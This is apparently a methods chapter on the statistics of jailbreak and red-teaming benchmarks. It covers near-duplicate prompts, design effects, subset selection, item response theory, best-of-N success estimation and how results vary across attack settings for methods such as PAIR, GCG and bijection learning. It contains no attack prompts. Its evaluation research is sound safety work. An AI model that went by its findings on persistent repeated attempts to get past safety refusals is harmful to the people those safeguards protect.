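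The team prepared the attack prompts in advance and sent each in a single message. Some of the attacks involve searching against a model, and the rules exclude any model used this way from the test. One such model was tested anyway, and the team noticed the overlap only after the run. With this design, the cost of testing each model doesn't include the search. Each added behavior requires eight plain responses and, if it runs under all 11 reported attacks, 88 attacked ones. The whole set would require at most 2,112 plain and 23,232 attacked responses. The team keeps the assignment of attacks to behaviors secret, so it is unclear how many responses it actually collected.

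Choosing the behaviors probably took more computing than testing the models. To choose them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts from an existing safety benchmark on 12 models. This produced about 144,000 responses, more than five times as many as the final run could have produced. Later users can save money by running a small list partly because its builders have already paid to run a large set of prompts.

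Outsiders can't rerun the benchmark because MLCommons shows the attack prompts only to authorized reviewers. Published prompts could help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts without making them any safer. Chao and colleagues published theirs. The choice to publish or withhold prompts has little to do with the length of the list, though a long secret list gives its owners more prompts to reserve for later versions.

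Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They give several likely reasons. Papers define success differently, and some count any response that isn't a clear refusal. Newer models resist some older attacks, and prompts tuned to one model often fail on others. Fang and colleagues came closer to the published rates because they copied each paper's conditions, whereas Maple and colleagues applied one set of conditions to all the attacks. Evidently, a published success rate can be reproducible under its original conditions and still be a poor predictor of the rate under different ones.

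The benchmark's own headline figure also fell, from a 19.8-point rise in unsafe responses under attack in version 0.5 to a 7.57-point rise (from 11.08% to 18.65%) in version 1.0, published a year later. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as progress in safety, because the models, behaviors, attacks and judge all differ between the versions. The change in models probably explains much of the drop. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average rise of about 21 points, close to the old figure, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

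With 24 behaviors per category, the benchmark is also too small for detailed results about a single model. For one model under one attack, the margin of error at a true rate of 17% is about ±15 points. Maple and colleagues publish results by category only as averages over all the models, partly because there are so few behaviors and partly because of the judge's error rate. They consider the plain-request baseline the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge. Doubling the list to 48 behaviors per category would add at most about 25,000 responses and reduce the ±15-point margin to ±11.

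## Choose which behaviors to keep

The formulas so far assume that each behavior is an independent draw from a wider class, but real lists contain near-duplicates. Chao and colleagues point out that AdvBench contains several dozen requests equivalent to asking how to build a bomb. A model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others, so the group may be worth only two or three independent behaviors even though it adds several dozen to the denominator.

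AdvBench also includes requests that no text model could fulfill, such as one for a music video that promotes gun violence. Unless the judge counts a willing but useless reply as a success, these requests lower the ASR of every attack and make a clean run more likely. For JBB-Behaviors, Chao and colleagues accepted only distinct requests for text.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, used a language model to turn each AdvBench prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of every pair. Over 45% of the prompts had a partner with a similarity of at least 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99, which makes them practically copies. In an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, nearly 94% of the problems had no partner at a threshold of 0.85, compared with about 11% of AdvBench's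 prompts. For their own tests, they kept one random prompt from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207.

HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors are much less repetitive than AdvBench's. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% had a near-duplicate in the set, compared with 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample. The results at 0.9 are harder to interpret because Golchin and Wetter write that about 85% of the behaviors are unique at that threshold but also report that removing duplicates left all 200. Under either result, HarmBench loses far fewer behaviors than AdvBench.

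These counts depend on the threshold, and no similarity score can determine which threshold is right. The effect of similar prompts on sample size depends on how often two of them get the same verdict, which the evaluator can measure directly.

### The design effect

Suppose a list of $n$ prompts consists of equally large families of similar prompts. Let $m$ be the number of prompts per family (earlier, $m$ counted responses per behavior), and let $r$ be the correlation between the verdicts on two prompts from the same family. At $r = 0$, family members agree no more often than any other two prompts do. At $r = 1$, they always agree. The variance of the measured ASR is then

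$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent behaviors that would give the same precision. With 520 prompts in families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective size is 274. With families of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective size is about 153. The table also gives the effective size of 520 prompts for other correlations.

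| Prompts per family | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 473 | 400 | 347 |
| 10 | 274 | 141 | 95 |
| 25 | 153 | 63 | 40 |

At an ASR of 50%, the margin of error is 4.3 points for 520 independent behaviors, 5.9 if the effective number of behaviors is 274, and 7.9 if it is 153.

Adding more prompts to the same families soon stops helping, because the effective size stays below the number of families divided by $r$. CySecBench has about 19 prompts for each of its 657 starting terms. If verdicts on prompts from the same term had a correlation of $r = 0.3$, its 12,662 prompts would be equivalent to about 1,950 independent ones, and adding more prompts on the same terms could not raise that above 2,190.

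Families in real lists have different sizes, and large ones do most of the damage. For unequal families, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_c m_c^2/n$, where $m_c$ is the size of family $c$. Suppose 36 of AdvBench's prompts asked for a bomb, with a correlation of 0.5, and the other 484 were all independent. The effective size would be about 235. Deleting 35 of the 36 would leave 485 independent prompts, so the shorter list would be about twice as informative. (This assumes that the evaluator wants bombs to count as one topic among hundreds. If they make up 7% of the misuse she cares about, deleting the prompts changes what the ASR measures.)

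Duplicates also weaken the evidence from a run with no failures. On AdvBench, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after such a run rises from 0.57% to 1.1% with an effective size of 274 and to 1.9% with 153. The run can't be used to estimate $r$, because all its verdicts are the same. A cautious evaluator can instead count each family as one trial, which gives a limit of 1.4% with Golchin and Wetter's 207 groups.

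### Estimate the correlation from a run

If a run has some successes and some failures, the evaluator can skip the assumption about $r$ and compute a clustered standard error. Miller's formula amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} e_i e_j,$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error and $e_i$ is the score on prompt $i$ minus the overall average $\bar s$. The sum takes each pair of prompts from the same family once. If both prompts score above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows.

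The adjustment can be large. In Miller's results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so the test was about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The correlation may well be higher between near-identical requests in a single language, so an assumed value of 0.1 looks optimistic.

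The evaluator estimates $r$ by averaging $e_i e_j$ over all pairs within families and dividing by $\bar s(1-\bar s)$. In an invented run on 50 pairs of similar prompts, the attack succeeds on both prompts in 10 pairs, on one in another 10, and on neither in 30. The ASR is 30% and the average product is 0.11, so the correlation is 0.11/0.21, or about 0.52. The 100 prompts therefore estimate the ASR about as precisely as 66 independent prompts would. The estimate of $r$ applies only to that attack on that model, and it is unreliable when there are few families.

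For a paired comparison, Miller applies the same method to the differences between the two scores. Duplicates do little harm if both attacks succeed on the whole family, because every difference is then zero, but they do a lot of harm if one attack does better on the family. In the earlier example, only attack A succeeded on 15 behaviors and only B on 5, which was just significant. If ten of those 15 were versions of one request, counting those ten as one would leave 6 against 5, and the evidence that A is better would be gone.

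Miller recommends reporting the number of families next to the number of questions. For a jailbreak benchmark, this takes one extra column in the results table, and readers could see whether 520 behaviors come from 520 separate families or fewer.

### Draw a smaller set

Someone who needs a shorter list can cut down an existing one in five steps.

1. Remove near-duplicates and impossible requests. A similarity score is useful for proposing pairs, but a person should decide whether two requests really ask for the same thing.
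2. Set a quota for each category before looking at any results.
3. Draw at random within each category, and publish the random seed.
4. Run several models that played no part in the selection on both the full set and the smaller one, and compare the success rates as well as the order of the models.
5. Freeze the list and give it a version number. Any later change, even the correction of a single behavior, gets a new number.

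If the categories in the full set differ in size but the subset takes the same number of behaviors from each, a plain average over the subset gives small categories more weight than they have in the full set. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each category's ASR by that category's share of the full set.

Quotas keep every category in the benchmark but add little precision. In Wang and colleagues' results, average success rates range from 17.5% for health consultation to 60.9% for government decision-making. These differences account for only about 6% of the variance of a single yes/no verdict, so quotas would narrow the margin of error by about 3%. The differences may be larger for a single model, in which case quotas would help more.

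In a list with many duplicates, it also makes sense to draw evenly from the families. At a correlation of 0.1, two prompts from each of 52 families have an effective size of 95, and the full 520 prompts have an effective size of 274, so a fifth of the prompts gives about a third of the information. Golchin and Wetter warn that a subset chosen without regard to families can include many prompts from the same one, which makes a method that handles that request well look better than it is.

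The check in step 4 should allow for sampling error. When the full set's ASR is 50%, a random 100 of its 400 behaviors should reproduce that rate to within about ±8.5 points, so a gap of 5 points doesn't indicate a bad draw. If the subset contains easier behaviors, the success rates of most models will rise together, so ten models that are all 5 points too high are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Such a shift distorts the rates but mostly preserves the models' ranking. An evaluator who redraws the subset until the numbers match has used those models for selection and needs different models for the check.

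### The price of claims about categories

Ten behaviors per category, the quota in JBB-Behaviors, are enough to represent a category in an overall score but give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate within that category. If an attack fails on all ten, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still 26%, as calculated earlier. With five behaviors, the limit is 45%. Lowering the limit to 3% takes 99 behaviors per category, or 990 for a list with ten categories.

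A category can easily show no successful jailbreaks by chance. If a benchmark had ten categories of ten prompts each, and the true success rate were 10% in every category, each category would have about a 35% chance of showing no successes. A typical results table would then have three or four zeros, and readers might mistake them for areas where the model is especially safe.

Wang and colleagues use five questions per category and report an interval for each category. They average each question's result over all models and attacks, so the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions. The intervals are 26.5 points wide on average, and the one for legal opinions runs from 8.1% to 54.6%. The gap between the highest and lowest categories remains statistically significant after correction for all 91 possible pairs, but Wang and colleagues accept that the choice of questions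 could change the order of the categories in the middle.

### Rates are harder to preserve than rankings

A smaller set can preserve the success rates of the full set, the order of the models or neither. The order can stay the same even when the rates change. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) tested small language models on five lists of harmful requests. TinyLlama had an ASR of 62% on AdvBench and 75% on StrongREJECT, while MobileLlama's ASR ranged from 22% to 43% across the lists. Yet these two models and DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model were in the same order on all five lists, with TinyLlama highest and MobileLlama lowest. Among models that rarely complied, the order did change between lists.

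This helps in judging Wang and colleagues' claim that their 70 questions give results consistent with larger benchmarks at a sixth of the cost. The sixth is relative to SORRY-Bench, which has 440 questions. They sent the unaltered requests from SORRY-Bench and four other sets to their models, and the same models came out as robust or vulnerable on all of them. Across models, the correlation with SORRY-Bench was 0.94 for assistance with crimes (35 questions) and 0.75 for unqualified advice (20 questions). A correlation doesn't change if every rate on one list is ten points higher, so these figures support a rough ranking, not agreement on the rates themselves. Wang and colleagues also find that average rates by domain are close, but averages over many models can agree while the rates of single models don't. The evidence is therefore strong only for using the 70 questions to sort models into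 safer and less safe groups when no attack is involved.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, tested whether its ranking depended on the choice of attacks. Raising the number of attacks per test situation from 21 to 63 left most of the ranking unchanged. Leaving out each attack's results on the model it was originally developed against didn't change the order at all. These checks support the ranking, but they don't cover the success rates.

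Other researchers choose the prompts that tell models apart best, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$, and each prompt $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability of a safe response is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

and the prompt's information about the model is $a_j^2 P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$. This is largest when the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. A prompt that every model refuses provides almost no information about their order.

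Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. In the adaptive version, each verdict determines which prompt the model gets next. They aimed to rank ten models held out from the fitting nearly as the full benchmark does, with a rank correlation above 0.90. On the benchmarks where they reached this target, they needed at most a fifth of the prompts, and on one with 5,694 prompts they needed only about a thousandth. Fixed subsets saved nearly as much.

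A rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models allows many ranking mistakes. If the first and second models swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. That is good enough for screening, but a developer deciding between two similar models needs a more accurate ranking. Adaptive selection also gives different models different prompts, so she would lose the benefit of a paired comparison.

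Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also tried to recover the full score. They fitted the method to 192 models and eight benchmarks, repeatedly holding out a quarter of the models for testing. The selected prompts predicted the held-out models' full scores more accurately than random sets with the same quotas, and about ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough for several individual benchmarks. A regression fitted on the other models converts results on the selected prompts into an estimate of the full score, so anyone who reuses the prompts and reports their raw ASR will get the wrong rate.

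### Selection for success, separation or variety

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) selects attack prompts instead of behaviors. Its method, JBDistill, runs existing attacks on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors with four small open models and keeps 500 of the resulting prompts. The paper judges a benchmark by three qualities. Effectiveness is the average ASR over the tested models. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. One of the two measures of diversity is coverage, the share of the original behaviors that still appear. The table gives the results for single-message attacks on ten models that weren't used in the selection.

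| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most successes on the four models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each behavior in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Best prompt for each behavior, then most successes | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average ASR by almost 29 points, so this method doesn't preserve rates, and Zhang and colleagues don't intend it to. It separated 32 of 45 pairs of models, compared with 39 for random selection, because prompts that work on nearly every model can't separate them. This trade-off isn't universal, since in the version with multi-message attacks, the combined rule in the last row beat random selection on both effectiveness and separability.

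The ranking was fairly stable across versions of the benchmark. Doubling the number of prompts to 1,000 reversed the order of one of the 45 pairs of models, and leaving out one family of development models reversed two or three. But all these versions used the same selection rule, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the rule itself favors some models.

With the most-successes rule, the 500 prompts cover only 155 behaviors, or about three per behavior. Zhang and colleagues computed their intervals with the bootstrap. If they resampled individual prompts, the intervals are too narrow, and resampling whole behaviors would fix this.

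### Prompts that separate today's models

Choosing prompts by how well they separate current models biases the success rate. Suppose current models have an average ASR of 20% on a list of 100 behaviors. If they all refuse the same 60, those 60 don't help rank them, and dropping them raises the average to 50%. The evaluator can correct for this by counting the 60 as refusals, but only as long as new models refuse them too. If next year's model complies with ten of them, or a new attack succeeds on them, the shorter list won't show it.

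Both item response studies drop behaviors of this kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove prompts on which all their models got the same verdict. Spagliardi and colleagues discard those with a variance of 0.01 or less, which is nearly the same rule for the number of models they have. Dropping them is reasonable for ranking current models but risky for claiming that failures are rare, because that claim depends on the behaviors that models have always refused.

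Even the ranking suffers if the selection follows chance patterns in a small group of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best in one half, and measured how well those prompts discriminated in the other. With an ordinary fit, the AdvBench prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination, and HarmBench prompts kept 38%. Assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A benchmark builder with results from only ten or twenty models should expect an even larger drop. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which builds tests for models that read images, describes its selection as optimal for separability, harmfulness and diversity, but any such optimum depends on the models that supplied the scores.

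Drawing behaviors at random within each category avoids all of these problems. It needs more behaviors to rank models as accurately, but it estimates the full set's ASR without a regression and remains valid for future models. One solution is to use a random core for the rates and add a block of discriminating prompts for the rankings, with the two scored separately.

### A frozen list or a renewed one

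The more often people use a small public list, the less a good score on it means. Apart from sample size, Kaur requires that a model pass because it is safe in general, and a model that has learned to refuse the listed requests may not be. Chao and colleagues sensibly suggest training defenses on their stored jailbreaks, but those defenses then need to be tested on other behaviors. Switching to another well-known list may not be enough, since 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come directly from AdvBench.

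People who design attacks can also overfit. Suppose a group tries 20 variants of an attack on the same 100 behaviors and reports the best result. If all 20 have a true ASR of 50% and their errors are independent, the best one's measured ASR will be about 9 points too high on average. With 520 behaviors, it would be about 4 points too high. Variants of one attack usually succeed on many of the same behaviors, which reduces this bias. Tuning on one part of the list and reporting results on the rest avoids the bias, provided that each family of near-duplicates is kept within one part.

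To test whether a model has learned the public list, an evaluator can write new behaviors to the same specification and compare the ASR on the two lists. If the ASR is 5% on the public list and 15% on the new one, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 140 behaviors on each, so a public list of 100 is slightly too short even for this fairly large gap.

Zhang and colleagues argue for renewing benchmarks regularly because of contamination and saturation, where models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes them. Their experiments measure how much renewal changes the ranking of models, but not how much contamination it removes. When they built a new set with none of the old prompts, but from the same 200 HarmBench behaviors, 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Renewing only the prompts helps when models have learned particular attack prompts, but less when they have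 learned to refuse those 200 requests in any wording.

Renewing the list makes new results harder to compare with old ones. With a frozen list, researchers can compare a new attack behavior by behavior with stored results from years ago. Once the list changes, a lower ASR may come from safer models or from harder behaviors, as with the two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Running several of the same models on both versions shows how much of the change comes from the list. Keeping some old behaviors also helps, but a small overlap supports only coarse comparisons. With 50 shared behaviors and split outcomes on 20% of them, the minimum detectable difference is about 17 percentage points.

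For most groups, the practical compromise is to freeze each version for a fixed period and hold back some unpublished behaviors, written to the same specification, to check for overfitting before releasing the next version. The reserve needs its own size calculation. Twenty unpublished behaviors would detect a model that had memorized the public list and failed on everything else, but would miss most smaller effects.

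## Divide a fixed budget between behaviors, repeated responses and attack settings

A budget of 1,000 responses can cover 1,000 behaviors once or 100 behaviors ten times. An evaluator can also use it to run one attack under several settings, such as a longer or shorter search. The best split depends on how much work it takes to add a new behavior compared with collecting another response to an old one. It also depends on whether she wants to measure the average success rate or the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

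### New behaviors or more responses to the same ones

For the ASR over a wider class of requests, write $B$ for the variance of the success chances between behaviors and $W$ for the average variance of a single verdict within one behavior. With $n$ behaviors and $k$ responses to each, the variance formula from earlier becomes

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}.$$

For yes/no verdicts, $B$ and $W$ add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true ASR. Suppose $B$ is 0.16 and $W$ is 0.05, which fits an ASR of 30%. The table shows what 1,000 responses can achieve with these values.

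| Behaviors × responses | Standard error of the ASR |
|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 4.1 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.9 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points |

Ten responses to each of 100 behaviors give an estimate only as precise as one response to each of 127 behaviors. Responses to the same behavior are correlated, much like responses to near-duplicate prompts, and the design effect measures the resulting loss of precision. The correlation is $B/(B+W)$, where $B$ is the variance between behaviors and $W$ is the variance within them, and it equals 0.76 here.

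If every response uses the same share of the budget, one response per behavior is best whatever $B$ and $W$ are. A response to a new behavior reduces both terms of the formula, while another response to a behavior already tested reduces only the second. In an example from Miller, success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $W$ is twice $B$. A second response to each question cuts the variance by a third, but doubling the number of questions would cut it by half.

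Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this on a different task, in which a language model searches the web and answers a question from the documents it finds. They measured how precisely three designs estimated the gap between two ways of searching. Each design used about 34 million tokens. With 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search, the standard error was 1.03 points. With 298 questions and three searches each, it was 1.18. With 174 questions, two searches each and five answers per search, it was 1.54.

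They also set the sampling temperature to zero, which cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%. The precision of the comparison hardly changed, as one would expect from Miller's argument about temperature.

### When each behavior needs its own search

A new behavior usually costs more than another response, because the attack first has to search for a prompt. Let $s$ be the cost of that search and $c$ the cost of one response with its verdict. A budget $C$ then pays for $n = C/(s + kc)$ behaviors, and the variance becomes

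$$\frac{1}{C}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)(s + kc) = \frac{1}{C}\left(Bs + Wc + Bck + \frac{Ws}{k}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $k$. Raising $k$ makes $Bck$ larger, because the evaluator can afford fewer behaviors, and makes $Ws/k$ smaller. Their sum is lowest at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{s}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}.$$

In the example, the best $k$ is about 18 when a search uses as much of the budget as 1,000 responses. When the evaluator replays stored prompts, $s$ is close to zero and the formula gives a value below 1, so she should draw one response per behavior and use as many behaviors as the budget allows.

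The next table applies the formula, with the same $B$ and $W$, to the token counts Chao and colleagues reported for their attacks. It assumes that a response and its verdict together use 1,000 tokens, all at the same price.

| Attack and target | Search cost, in responses | Best $k$ | Reduction in standard error compared with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored prompts | about 0 | 1 | none |
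| Prompt with RS on Vicuna | 3 | 1 | none |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 12 | 2 | 3% |
| Prompt with RS on GPT-4 | 515 | 13 | 11% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 17,000 | 73 | 12% |

Repeated responses are worth sampling after a GCG search, since 73 of them add less than half a percent to the compute. But with these values of $B$ and $W$, the reduction never exceeds 13%, however much compute the search takes, because repeated responses don't reduce the variance between behaviors.

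The same rule has long been used in medical trials, where recruiting a patient costs more than measuring one again. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. Taking four instead of one lowers the total cost from 12,180 units to 8,400, but taking three or five costs only 2% to 3% more than taking four. The optimum is just as flat for jailbreaks, where any $k$ from 5 to 50 keeps the standard error within 2% of its minimum at a cost ratio of 1,000.

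As a quick rule, a second response is worthwhile only if the search uses more than $2B/W$ times as much of the budget as a response, which is 6.4 times in the example. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a study of automated research, applies a similar test to programs written by AI. In one setting, repeating a program's evaluation would be worthwhile if producing the program took at least 13.0 times as long as evaluating it, but the actual ratio was 2.6. In another, the threshold was 9.5 and the actual ratio was 3.7. One evaluation per program was therefore best in both settings.

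Those ratios measure time, and measuring a different resource can change the answer. Ning and colleagues found that more questions clearly beat more answers per search when they counted tokens, but not when they counted dollars. When searches were free, the two designs were almost equal per dollar, with a wide interval. Discounts for repeated input probably explain much of this, because all five answers start from the same documents. An evaluator should therefore do the calculation in whatever she is short of, whether that is money, processor time or queries under a provider's daily limit.

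### A pilot to estimate the two variances

An evaluator can estimate $W$ by drawing two responses per behavior in a pilot and halving the share of behaviors on which the two verdicts differ. If 10% of behaviors get one success and one failure, $W$ is about 0.05. Subtracting $W$ from $p(1-p)$ gives $B$.

The pilot can be small. If the verdicts differ on 5 of 50 behaviors, the Wilson interval for that share runs from about 4% to 21%. At an ASR of 30% and a cost ratio of 1,000, the best $k$ could then be anywhere from 11 to 32, but choosing the wrong end of this range would increase the standard error by less than 2%.

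Many attacks also search partly at random, which adds a third source of variance. A second search for the same behavior might find a better prompt, and more responses to the first prompt can't show this. Ning and colleagues use a formula with three terms for this situation. In the notation used here, with $t$ searches per behavior and $k$ responses per search, it is

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{S}{nt} + \frac{W}{ntk},$$

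where $S$ is the variance between searches for the same behavior. It is hard to separate $S$ from $B$ with few searches. When Ning and colleagues went from two searches to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to searches rose from 16.5% to 55.0%. If an evaluator only wants to know how the standard error changes with more behaviors, she doesn't need this separation. She can keep $t$ and $k$ as they were in the pilot and divide the pilot's standard error by the square root of the increase in $n$. Ning and colleagues predicted the standard errors of their three designs this way to within 3.5%, although two of the designs used fewer answers or more searches per question than their pilot.

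Paired comparisons favor more repeated responses. Miller's formula for them replaces $B$ with $\omega^2$, the between-behavior variance of the difference in success chances, which is small if the same behaviors are easy for both attacks. The two response variances add up. If each attack has the values from the example and their success chances have a correlation of 0.9, $\omega^2$ is only 0.032, while the response variance is 0.10. For two attacks that each use as much of the budget as PAIR on Vicuna, the best $k$ rises from 2 to 6. On a list fixed at 100 behaviors, going from one response per behavior to ten would lower the standard error of the gap from 3.6 points to 2.0.

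### At least one success in many tries

All of this concerns the average success rate. An attacker who can try 1,000 times cares about the chance of at least one success. We write this chance as ASR@$N$ for $N$ tries, and Halder and colleagues write it as $\Pi_k$. Testing a million behaviors with one response each would give an extremely precise estimate of ASR@1 but almost no information about ASR@1,000.

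Someone with $k$ responses per behavior can calculate ASR@$N$ for any $N$ up to $k$. If $x$ of the responses to a behavior are successes, the chance that a random $N$ of them include at least one is

$$1 - \binom{k-x}{N}\Big/\binom{k}{N},$$

and the average over behaviors is the estimate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, collected 100 responses to each of 100 behaviors for every condition they tested. With the example's variances, that layout has a standard error of 4.0 points for the average ASR, and the same 10,000 responses spread over 10,000 behaviors would have one of about 0.5.

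Predicting the success rate for more than $k$ tries requires a model. Treating each behavior's observed success rate as its true chance of success per try usually overestimates safety at 1,000 tries, because it assumes that any behavior without an observed success is unbreakable. If the true chance is 1 in 500, an evaluator making 100 tries will see no success 82% of the time, but an attacker making 1,000 tries will succeed at least once 86% of the time.

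Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that avoids this mistake. It assumes that the success chances of the behaviors follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The method chooses the curve that makes the observed success counts most likely, so a behavior with no successes counts as one with a low chance, not a zero chance. A behavior with chance $p$ survives $N$ tries with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ when $N$ is large, which gives

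$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}k)\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of behaviors after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Ten times as many tries divide the unbroken 40% by about 2.5, so ASR@1,000 is about 84%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, it would be only 75%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

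The paper tested SABER on 159 HarmBench behaviors with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per behavior, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the results table averages 1.66.) The naive prediction was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, and exact in the other. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of 6 points. SABER needed 15,900 responses per combination, while measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 159,000.

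The average error is small partly because eight of the 12 true rates were above 90%, which leaves little room for error. But in the two combinations with the lowest rates, 72% and 75%, the errors were only 2.1 and 0.9 points. A tenfold extrapolation therefore looks reasonable for attacks like these. Extrapolating much further is riskier, because the basic model implies that every behavior eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some share of behaviors never breaks, but 100 tries can hardly distinguish a zero chance of success per try from a chance of 1 in 10,000.

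In a simulation with 159 behaviors, SABER's estimate of the curve was almost as stable with 50 responses per behavior as with 1,000, while adding behaviors kept improving it. On real data, using fewer behaviors also made fairly little difference. Cutting the list from 159 to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. Ten responses per behavior were enough for some shorter-range predictions. For example, SABER's prediction of ASR@50 for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was off by 0.25 points, while the naive approach was off by almost 23.

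Repeated tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR@1 than one that makes random changes to the text, but the second attack was ahead by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries it led by 93% to 75%. An evaluator with one response per behavior would rank these two attacks the wrong way round for a persistent attacker, and a longer list would only make her more confident in that ranking. (Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries, so the comparison needs a judge with few false alarms.)

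The same distinction matters for the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card. If one bad response among the five was enough to flag a prompt, the 1.2% of prompts flagged is an ASR@5, and the ASR@1 could be between 0.24% and 1.2%. Publishing the number of successes for each prompt would have let readers calculate the ASR@1 and estimate $B$ and $W$.

### Several settings of one attack

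Most attacks have settings, and papers often report only the one that worked best. Kaur notes that a measured failure rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule and how responses are sampled, so it can change while the model stays the same. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured how much it changes across settings. The study used 100 HarmBench behaviors and ran PAIR under nine settings on two small open models, and the bijection learning attack under 36 settings on three.

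They propose two measures to report alongside the best ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the average ASR, divided by the best. It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of behaviors on which at least one setting succeeded.

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Average ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
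|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The gaps between attack settings are much larger than the sampling error that most of the calculations in earlier sections try to reduce. With 100 behaviors, an ASR of 81% has a margin of error of about 8 points, while the best and average settings on the same model differ by 65 points.

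However, Variant Sensitivity depends heavily on which settings researchers include. On Qwen3-0.6B, the attack never succeeded in 24 of the 36 settings. Leaving those out would triple the average to 21% and lower the measure from 0.86 to 0.59, with no change to the attack. Six of PAIR's nine settings also gave it fewer rounds to refine its prompts. On Mistral-7B, the measure is 0.14 among the three settings with the full number of rounds, compared with 0.43 across all nine, so much of the apparent sensitivity comes from cutting the number of rounds. The measure means little without a list of the settings tested, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask researchers to provide.

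Union Coverage has a different problem, because more settings also mean more tries. For bijection learning, each behavior got one response under each of 36 settings, so the union is partly an ASR@36. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that different settings succeed on different behaviors, but random variation between responses could produce the same pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, if each setting had succeeded on a random set of behaviors, the union would have been about 64%, above the 43% they found. Running the best setting 36 times on every behavior would be a good control. If that also covered 43%, the other settings would have added nothing beyond extra tries.

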